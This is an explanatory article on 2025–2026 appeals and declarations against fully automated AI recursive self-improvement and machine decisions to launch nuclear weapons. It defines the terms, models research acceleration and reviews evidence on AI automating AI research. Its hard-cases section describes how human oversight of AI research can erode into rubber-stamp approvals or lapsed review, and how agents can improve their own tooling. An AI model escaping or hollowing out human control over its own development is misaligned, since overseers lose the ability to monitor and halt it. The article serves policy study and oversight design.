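# International commitments against fully automated AI self-improvement and machine decisions to launch nuclear weapons

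## The declarations that ask for these commitments

In July 2026, participants in a conference at the Vatican adopted the Rome Declaration, a public appeal about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. They asked governments to limit AI that improves itself without human involvement and to keep machines from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Other groups published similar requests in 2025 and 2026. Heads of government signed their own AI declarations in the autumn of 2026, but those contain neither request.

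The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), states that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The ban would not apply to a developer that can monitor this process and stop it.

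The participants wrote that the final decision to launch nuclear weapons "should never be made by an automated system". They also asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve "meaningful human control". The word "never" applies only to the final launch decision. The treaty would also cover the systems that detect an attack and inform a leader, but it would prohibit only "reckless" integration, a term the text does not define.

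In neighbouring passages, the participants call for nuclear measures that would matter even if machines had no part in launch decisions. They want nuclear-armed states to give leaders more time to decide, abandon postures that call for firing on warning of an attack, and carry out "fail-safe reviews" of their forces. They also want governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" possible, which goes well beyond the self-improvement clause.

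Two slightly different versions of the text are in circulation. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the copy published by The Elders, an organisation of former political leaders and peace campaigners, has "An automated system should never make the final decision" where the Assembly's version has the sentence the other way round. The Elders' copy also lacks a phrase about strategic stability near the end. The self-improvement clause is the same in both, and the different word order doesn't change the meaning of the launch sentence. Negotiators of a treaty would still have had to agree on one authentic text.

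### Who adopted the Rome Declaration

Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people attended the gathering from 14 to 16 July. They included Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, clergy of several faiths, nuclear specialists from over 30 institutions, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The heading of the text attributes it to "the participants", so all of them count as adopters. A smaller group of over a dozen laureates signed it at the Capitol in Rome on 16 July, as Diaz-Maurin reported in *AI for peace* (2026).

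None of these people could bind a state. According to The Elders, Juan Manuel Santos signed in 2026. He could have made commitments for Colombia as its president, but he left office in 2018 and signed for himself. Likewise, engineers do not commit their employers to anything by attending a conference.

Clarke noted that the organisers saw a need for urgent follow-up, and quoted Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, on the declaration: "its practical value will depend on what follows". Gryazin's point was that governments and international organisations would have to turn the principles into rules. The Rome meeting was itself a follow-up to one in Chicago a year earlier, where about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The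 Chicago group asked states for more dialogue about the scientific, legal and military implications of AI. The 2026 declaration included AI in its title and went further by asking for a treaty.

### What the two clauses are about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, used "frontier" a little more loosely, for any highly capable general-purpose model, as Computer Weekly reported. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

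Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers have the network predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training reward the model for helpful answers and for finishing tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. After that, the developer normally doesn't change the weights. Running the model means giving it a request and computing an answer piece by piece. When a model works as an agent, this happens in a loop. The model produces a command, a computer executes it, and the result becomes new input for the model.

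A model ordinarily improves only when researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code, collect data, test the idea on a small scale and then start a new training run. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would take over this work. AI research is fully automated when every step of developing a new AI system can go ahead without human work or decisions. On 29 July 2026, two weeks after the Vatican meeting, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". Clarke called its closing request vague, with some reason, because the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development but did not say what pace would be too fast.

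Compute is the processing power used to train, run and experiment with AI systems, and engineers measure it in operations or chips. It often comes up in discussions of limits on AI because chips and data centres are physical objects that an inspector can count, unlike research ideas.

The nuclear clause concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which covers the people, procedures, sensors and links by which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and passes orders. US doctrine has a narrower term, NC2, for the president's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns against confusing the two. The distinction matters for the Rome text because a rule about the final decision applies to NC2, while most of the tasks a military might give to AI, such as reading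 satellite data or routing messages, are elsewhere in NC3. Machine output that informs a human decision without replacing it is called decision support.

The other complication is the time available to decide. Under launch-on-warning, where a state would fire after its sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed, a leader may have minutes. In other crises there may be days or weeks. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it can go ahead, is possible in either case. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard because the person must also have the information, time and authority to refuse, which is much harder to achieve when there are only minutes to decide.

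Verification is how parties to a commitment check that the others are keeping it, for example by sending inspectors to count missiles. A confidence-building measure, such as telling a rival about a missile test in advance, is weaker because it lowers suspicion without proving compliance. Neither of the Rome clauses includes a method of verification, although the participants listed verification among the mechanisms a general slowdown would need.

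### Two other appeals

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a few months older than the Rome text; The Mainstream (2026), an Indian news site, covered it in early March. A single sentence in Human Statement's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, labelled "No Reckless Architectures", covers both dangers. It states that nobody may design AI systems that can copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist being shut down, "or control weapons of mass destruction". The campaign Stop the Race to Replace collects signatures from the general public, with a name, a country and an e-mail address.

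The Pro-Human clause is stricter than Rome in one respect, since it makes no exception for developers who can monitor and halt the process. It also restricts design, whereas the Rome participants wanted to restrict the activity of starting or permitting fully automated self-improvement. A system with the forbidden ability would therefore break the Pro-Human rule even if nobody ever used that ability. On the weapons side, the clause is wider because weapons of mass destruction include chemical and biological ones, but its scope is uncertain because it doesn't define "control". A program that recommends a strike to a president probably doesn't control the weapon, though one that transmits the launch order might.

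The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, urges governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It lists dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but the Call itself names no particular red line. People often cite it as a demand for bans on AI self-improvement and machine decisions to launch nuclear weapons, though it mentions neither.

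Those two come from examples that circulate with the Call. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* lists a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI under uses, and a ban on systems replicating or significantly improving themselves without "explicit human authorization" under behaviours. The second requires someone to approve the improvement, whereas the Rome clause requires only that someone be able to stop it. The campaign's prominent supporters include Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, whose statements are on the home page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Signatories endorsed the idea of red lines, but not necessarily these two.

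### Appeals, political declarations, UN resolutions and treaties

Reports on these texts tend to use "call", "declaration" and "agreement" almost interchangeably, and the titles don't make the differences clear. The Rome Declaration is an appeal, a public request that anyone can issue and that binds nobody. Appeals that succeed do so by changing what officials, employees and voters think governments should do.

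A political declaration is a public commitment by states that is not legally binding, and some declarations state this explicitly. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers from both countries signed that November, states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". A government that breaks a political declaration risks embarrassment and its partners' anger, but no other state can take it to court. The advantage is that leaders can conclude one quickly and without asking a parliament to ratify it.

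All 193 UN member states may vote on a General Assembly resolution, with one vote each and no veto. These resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own business, such as its budget. They are useful partly because a recorded vote shows which nuclear-armed states voted for, voted against or abstained, information that no appeal can provide.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty that the Rome participants want could likewise become law without affecting any state's launch systems. A binding treaty may also lack a means of verification, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does by having no inspectorate. Perhaps for such reasons, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*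 leaves the form of commitment open. It proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit to effective human control over nuclear use, "through coordinated action or ideally a binding agreement".

### What heads of government signed in 2026

On 21 September 2026 Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched an international statement on advanced AI, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who joined made three requests:

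1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

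The text mentions neither self-improvement nor nuclear weapons. It comes closest in a general sentence that AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control". Full automation of AI research could arguably also be a capability threshold at which states ought to meet, but the leaders did not define any thresholds.

At launch, the statement had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye, but no nuclear-armed state. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France had not signed, as well as Britain, India, the United States and China, but cautioned that not signing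 does not necessarily mean opposing the statement. Leaders of other countries can still sign.

Nearly all of the 22 are presidents, prime ministers or foreign ministers, whom the law of treaties presumes able to bind their states. But they chose non-binding wording for their political declaration, and its content is close to an appeal. They "call for" steps, several of which their own governments would have to take, and they ask states only to explore the idea of the new institution.

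France and Britain were among the nine states that signed the next text on 9 November, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl publishes it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée, the host, as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories credit the September statement as groundwork, but this does not make France or Britain a party to that statement. The states and companies "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to "loss of control" and to misuse in the "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) domains. The nuclear item concerns people misusing AI to cause such harm, and the text does not mention launch decisions.

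In the Paris text, developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models' operations, "including during training and internal use", which comes fairly close to the Rome clause. Automated AI research would take place at those stages, well before any release, so a working shutdown mechanism would supply half of what the Rome participants demanded. But the Paris text does not mention self-improvement, and it contains no ban to which the mechanism could be attached as a condition. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA, which had helped organise the Red Lines campaign, complained that the text lacks teeth. The complaint is fair by the campaign's own measure, since the text contains no red line and no enforcement mechanism of its own.

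Nuclear-armed governments have dealt with launch decisions separately, for example in an understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024. The table covers the texts about AI more broadly.

| Text | Who issued it | Legal force | Automated self-improvement | Nuclear launch by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Private signatories | None (appeal) | Only in accompanying examples | Only in accompanying examples |
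| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Campaign coalition | None (appeal) | Yes, as a design ban | Yes, within a ban on AI control of weapons of mass destruction |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Assembly participants | None (appeal) | Yes, unless developers can monitor and halt it | Yes, for the final decision, plus a call for a treaty against "reckless integration" |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI developers and corporate leaders | None (appeal) | Yes, as a request for tools to pace it | No |
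| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders at launch | None (political declaration) | No | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | None (political declaration) | No, though developers promise shutdown mechanisms | No |

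## What counts as fully automated self-improvement

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) sets a condition on "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" but doesn't define the phrase. Each part of the phrase narrows what it covers.

"Self-improvement" is a slightly misleading name, since a model in use normally keeps the same weights. But it can do research that produces a new model with different weights, so the "self" is a line of models, each better than the one before. The improvement must also include the ability to do AI research. If an AI system designed a much better weather-forecasting model, AI would be improving AI, but the process would end there because the weather model couldn't design anything.

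"Recursive" means that the AI produced by one round of research carries out the next round. A laboratory that used AI to design one new model and then went back to human researchers would have automated its research temporarily, but not recursively.

A process is "fully automated" if no step needs a person, even if people watch it and can stop it. If human oversight ruled out full automation, no fully automated process could qualify for the exception in the Rome clause. People would also still build the data centres and pay for the electricity, because the term covers only the research.

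Writers differ on how strictly to interpret "fully". *When AI builds itself*, a paper published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Scientific American's news story about the paper described systems that build their successors "with little human input", which is very different from no human input.

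### The steps of AI research

Whether a laboratory has automated everything depends on what "everything" includes. The development of a new model involves roughly six kinds of work.

1. Ideas. Researchers decide which problems deserve attention and what might solve them. If a machine did this, it would choose its own questions, such as whether a different way of ordering the training data would help, and would drop the unpromising ones.
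2. Code. Engineers write the programs that prepare data, train the network and run it. A machine doing this would start from a goal and produce working software, including the repairs when something breaks.
3. Experiments. Researchers try an idea on a small model, read the results and judge whether to believe them. A machine would have to notice when a good result came from a mistake in the set-up.
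4. Training runs. Someone commits a large amount of compute to one design for weeks or months. With this step automated, a machine would start the run, deal with crashes and decide when to stop.
5. Evaluation. The laboratory tests the new model for ability and for dangerous behaviour. A machine would choose the tests and judge the answers, so one model would be deciding whether its successor was safe.
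6. The decision to deploy. A machine would put the new model into use. For recursion the important deployment is internal, when the new model takes over the research. Release to the public can come much later or never.

In practice, the steps overlap and researchers go back and forth between them, but the list helps sort out several ordinary techniques that people sometimes describe as AI improving itself.

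In AI-assisted coding, a person sets a goal, a model writes the program, and someone usually reviews it. This automates only one item on the list, no matter how much code the model writes.

Automated parameter search is an older technique in which a program trains many small models with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and keeps the settings that score best. It can run unattended, but people choose which settings to vary and what to measure. It is not recursive, because the search program does not get better at searching.

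Developers also train models on text generated by other models, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. This process is somewhat recursive because it can be repeated over many generations of models. But the generated text is only one part of training, and people normally decide what the model should generate, which examples to discard and what the next model is for. Distillation is a special case in which developers train a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The imitating model generally ends up near or below the stronger one in ability, so distillation does more to spread existing abilities than to extend the frontier.

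Self-play is the technique closest to fully automated self-improvement. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and each stronger version gave the next one a stronger opponent. This loop was automatic, recursive and very effective. But AlphaZero got better at chess, not at designing learning programs, and the learning method DeepMind's researchers had written stayed the same throughout.

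### Why "fully" matters

Suppose machines take over a share *f* of the work of AI research and do it *s* times faster than people did. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before, and the automated share now takes *f*/*s*. The whole process therefore runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after a similar calculation about programs that run partly in parallel. The table takes machines that work 100 times faster than people, and then machines so fast that their share takes no time at all.

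| Share of the work automated | Overall gain with machines 100 times faster | Overall gain if the machines' share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

Going from 95% to 100% automation multiplies the gain by about six. More importantly, the right-hand column shows that while people do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can't become more than 20 times faster, however much the machines improve.

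The formula is crude. It measures shares by the time each task took before automation, and assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed and that people and machines take turns. A real laboratory would move staff to bottlenecks, let them work while the machines were running, and skip some steps, so the true gain could be higher than the table suggests. Still, the work left to people does seem to limit the gain. Anthropic reported that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code with AI.

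### The feedback model

Amdahl's law treats the speed of the machines as fixed. In recursive self-improvement, that speed would rise with each round. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

Economists describe this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. "Software" here means how much useful AI work a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. If *r* is 1.5, doubling that effort gives one and a half doublings of software, but if *r* is 0.7, it gives less than one, because the easy discoveries are gone.

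Now suppose AI does all the research. Each time software doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. Against that, the next doubling is harder. One doubling of software requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so every doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. Dividing the extra effort by the doubled speed gives the time for each doubling, relative to the last:

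2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.5 this is 0.79, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each doubling takes about a third longer. When *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and each doubling takes the same time.

Small differences in *r* compound quickly. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take a little over two years at *r* = 1.5, five years at *r* = 1 and nearly 27 years at *r* = 0.7. Full automation would not guarantee explosive progress. With a low *r*, the laboratory's progress would speed up when machines took over the research, then slow down for a long time.

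The word "fully" matters for a second reason in the model. If people keep a fixed share of the work and never get faster at it, research effort per month eventually levels off at the ceiling in the right-hand column of the table. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, which is 1.59 even at *r* = 1.5. Progress could still be very fast by today's standards, but it would be slowing down. AI improvements keep increasing research effort only if the human share is zero or shrinking towards zero.

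All this depends on strong assumptions, above all that compute does not limit research. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so if a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be waiting for chips. The model also assumes that *r* stays constant, although software improvements must eventually reach some physical limit. Finally, it assumes that training a new AI system takes no time, but a training run may last months, and the next generation can't start work until the run is over.

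Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the model to data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast research effort had grown, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. They thought that limits on compute and training time would slow progress but not necessarily prevent acceleration. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the top. The published estimates lean towards acceleration but don't rule out deceleration.

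Such estimates may also be too high. Laboratories greatly increased their compute while they were hiring more researchers. If the extra experiments produced some of the progress, an estimate that credits all of it to the researchers makes *r* too large. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the effects of compute and research labour, using data from four AI companies. One version of their analysis implied that more research labour can make up for a lack of compute. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, implied that it can't, so the model's most important assumption remains one of the least settled.

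### How much of AI research machines do now

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

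Engineers producing eight times as much code may speed up research by much less than that. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Faster coding then can't raise even the amount of code beyond a ceiling. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, the ceiling is a doubling, as in the first row of the table. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken seven-eighths of the time, which is hard to believe of research staff. More likely, the extra code is partly work that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic describes such work, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs.

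AI models are very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training. Comparisons between models, and with people, are more informative.

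Anthropic also let a team of Claude agents run a project on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In terms of the six steps, the agents handled code, experiments and the smaller ideas, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

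The paper also offers some evidence on training runs. After a software upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs crashed. An engineer gave Claude the problem with very little explanation, and it found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic said this usually takes two or three days. This is maintenance of a training run, and the paper has no comparable example of Claude deciding by itself to commit the company's compute to a new frontier model.

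#### Judgement

Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic's staff took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models had become useful for catching mistakes, which is part of research, but they rarely improved on a researcher's good decision.

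METR got a similar result with different tasks. It is best known for measuring time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's summary of the figures for its own models, the horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in a study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

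Some of the new tasks had no answer that a computer could check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result matters for the definition because a laboratory without humans would need machines that can design good tests for models more capable than any before.

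Anthropic had made the same distinction in June, writing that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Newsroom America also reported comments from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any particular estimate in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler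 (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The larger worry is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, which involves half-finished code, unclear requests and colleagues who know things that nobody wrote down. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may close as the tools improve, but a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a model can do a full day of a researcher's job.

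#### The speed of research at one company

Another approach is to measure how fast a laboratory's models improve, rather than looking at individual tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they measured progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was confident that faster growth in training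 compute did not explain the acceleration.

The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The measured acceleration may also be narrower than it sounds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train for it directly.

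Even taken at face value, a doubling of speed is far from full automation. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory would run twice as fast if machines did 56% of its work at ten times human speed. (The comparison is loose, because the formula is about the speed of the work and METR measured the speed of the results.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought that it already had. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk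 Report* (2026). It judged it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

A company can therefore cross a threshold for acceleration while people still do much of the research. Nothing in this evidence amounts to fully automated self-improvement by the strict definition, and Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and emphasised that METR saw no clear bottleneck. That timeline is possible, but the extrapolation assumes that judgement will improve as steadily as coding has, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might help to settle how soon full automation will arrive.

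### Four hard cases

In the first case, AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code, but people approve each training run. This is not fully automated under the definition, since a step requires a human decision, but it could be nearly as fast. Suppose a new model used to take 1,000 hours of human work, including two hours for approvals. If machines do the other 998 hours of work 100 times faster, the laboratory runs about 83 times faster than before, compared with 100 times faster if no people were involved. A rule that applies only to full automation would therefore not cover this laboratory, even though it would have most of the speed that worries people. The approvals do give someone a regular chance to refuse. Whether that's enough depends on how well that person understands what the machines are proposing.

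An approval should count as a human decision only if it meets the standard of meaningful human control and the person would in fact refuse a bad proposal. Otherwise, any laboratory could escape the definition by hiring one person to approve every training run without reading anything. It would formally have a human in the loop and could truthfully say that no run starts without a person's consent. A better test than whether somebody pressed a button is whether the research would change if a script that always answers yes replaced that person. In this case, it would not.

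In practice, human review can decline gradually from careful to nonexistent. When there is more code than reviewers can read, they sample it, skim it, or rely on an AI summary. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer to read proposed changes, and found in a retrospective analysis that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is a sensible use of AI, but it also moves a judgement from people to machines. A laboratory could stop reviewing code without ever deciding to, so it might be impossible to name the date when it became fully automated.

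An agent can improve without any change to its model's weights by rewriting the software around the model, which includes its instructions, its notes and the programs it can call. This could make it noticeably better at research overnight, with no training run. It isn't recursive self-improvement if "AI system" means the model alone, but it can be if the term includes the surrounding software and the better tools help the agent make still better ones. The wider definition fits the feedback model, which counts anything that gets more useful work from the same compute as software, and Eth and Davidson also include this surrounding software in theirs. The gains may run out sooner with the weights fixed, because good instructions can't supply an ability that the model lacks, but a definition based on training runs would miss this kind of improvement entirely.

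Finally, one company's model might do the research for another company's model. Anthropic's wording is a system that develops "its own successor", so it isn't clear whether this case counts. If all that matters is that the improved systems do the next round of research, ownership makes no difference. Company A's model could build company B's, which could then build the next model for either company. The loop would be complete even if no model built its own company's next model.

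It matters whether the new model is better than the one that built it. A small laboratory that uses a leading model to build a weaker one is catching up, which may be important commercially but doesn't start a new round of improvement at the frontier. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard relied on this difference in a June 2026 proposal, quoted in Willison (2026), that the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard thought that the frontier then wouldn't advance, "by definition". That holds only as long as the others are behind. If one of them used its competitor's model to build a better one, the frontier would advance.

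## How limits on self-improvement are worded, and the arguments over them

A definition of fully automated self-improvement would establish which research a limit covers. Negotiators would still have to decide what a laboratory may do, under what conditions, and who judges whether it has met them. Existing proposals differ on all three.

### Five kinds of limit

The Rome clause is a conditional ban. Under it, organisations should not "initiate" fully automated self-improvement, and governments should not "permit" it, unless somebody has the means to monitor the systems and, if needed, halt them. The clause would allow a laboratory with those means to run the process at any speed and for any length of time.

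Scientists from China and the West had proposed a different rule two years earlier, at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed that AI must not replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not amount to a government accepting them.

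The Beijing rule requires human "assistance", so read literally it bans fully automated self-improvement, even if someone can switch the process off. The example that circulates with the Global Call for AI Red Lines requires only human authorisation. The Beijing signatories didn't say how much assistance would be enough. They did extend the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it appears to apply regardless of ownership, including when one company's model builds another company's. It doesn't cover a model that builds a clearly weaker one.

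A third kind of limit lasts until someone shows that self-improvement is safe. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent an open letter to states and AI developers on 14 September 2026. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) says the letter asked countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), Türk also called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wanted the states that host frontier companies to require incident reports and verify what the models can do.

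Ten days later, a group of civil society organisations took up the request in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. They asked governments to limit self-improvement "until it can be done safely", and complained that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". Under their proposal, governments would turn those company limits into one common, independently verified threshold. An authority with legal powers would then require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company, meet safety requirements.

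This moves the burden of proof. The Rome clause allows a developer with working controls to go ahead even if nobody knows how the successor models will behave, whereas the September wording makes that uncertainty the reason to wait. But "limit" is a weaker word than "ban", and the signatories left open how much automated research could continue in the meantime and what evidence would end the wait. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he instead asked every country for "a halt" to the development of recursive self-improvement, with no condition for lifting it.

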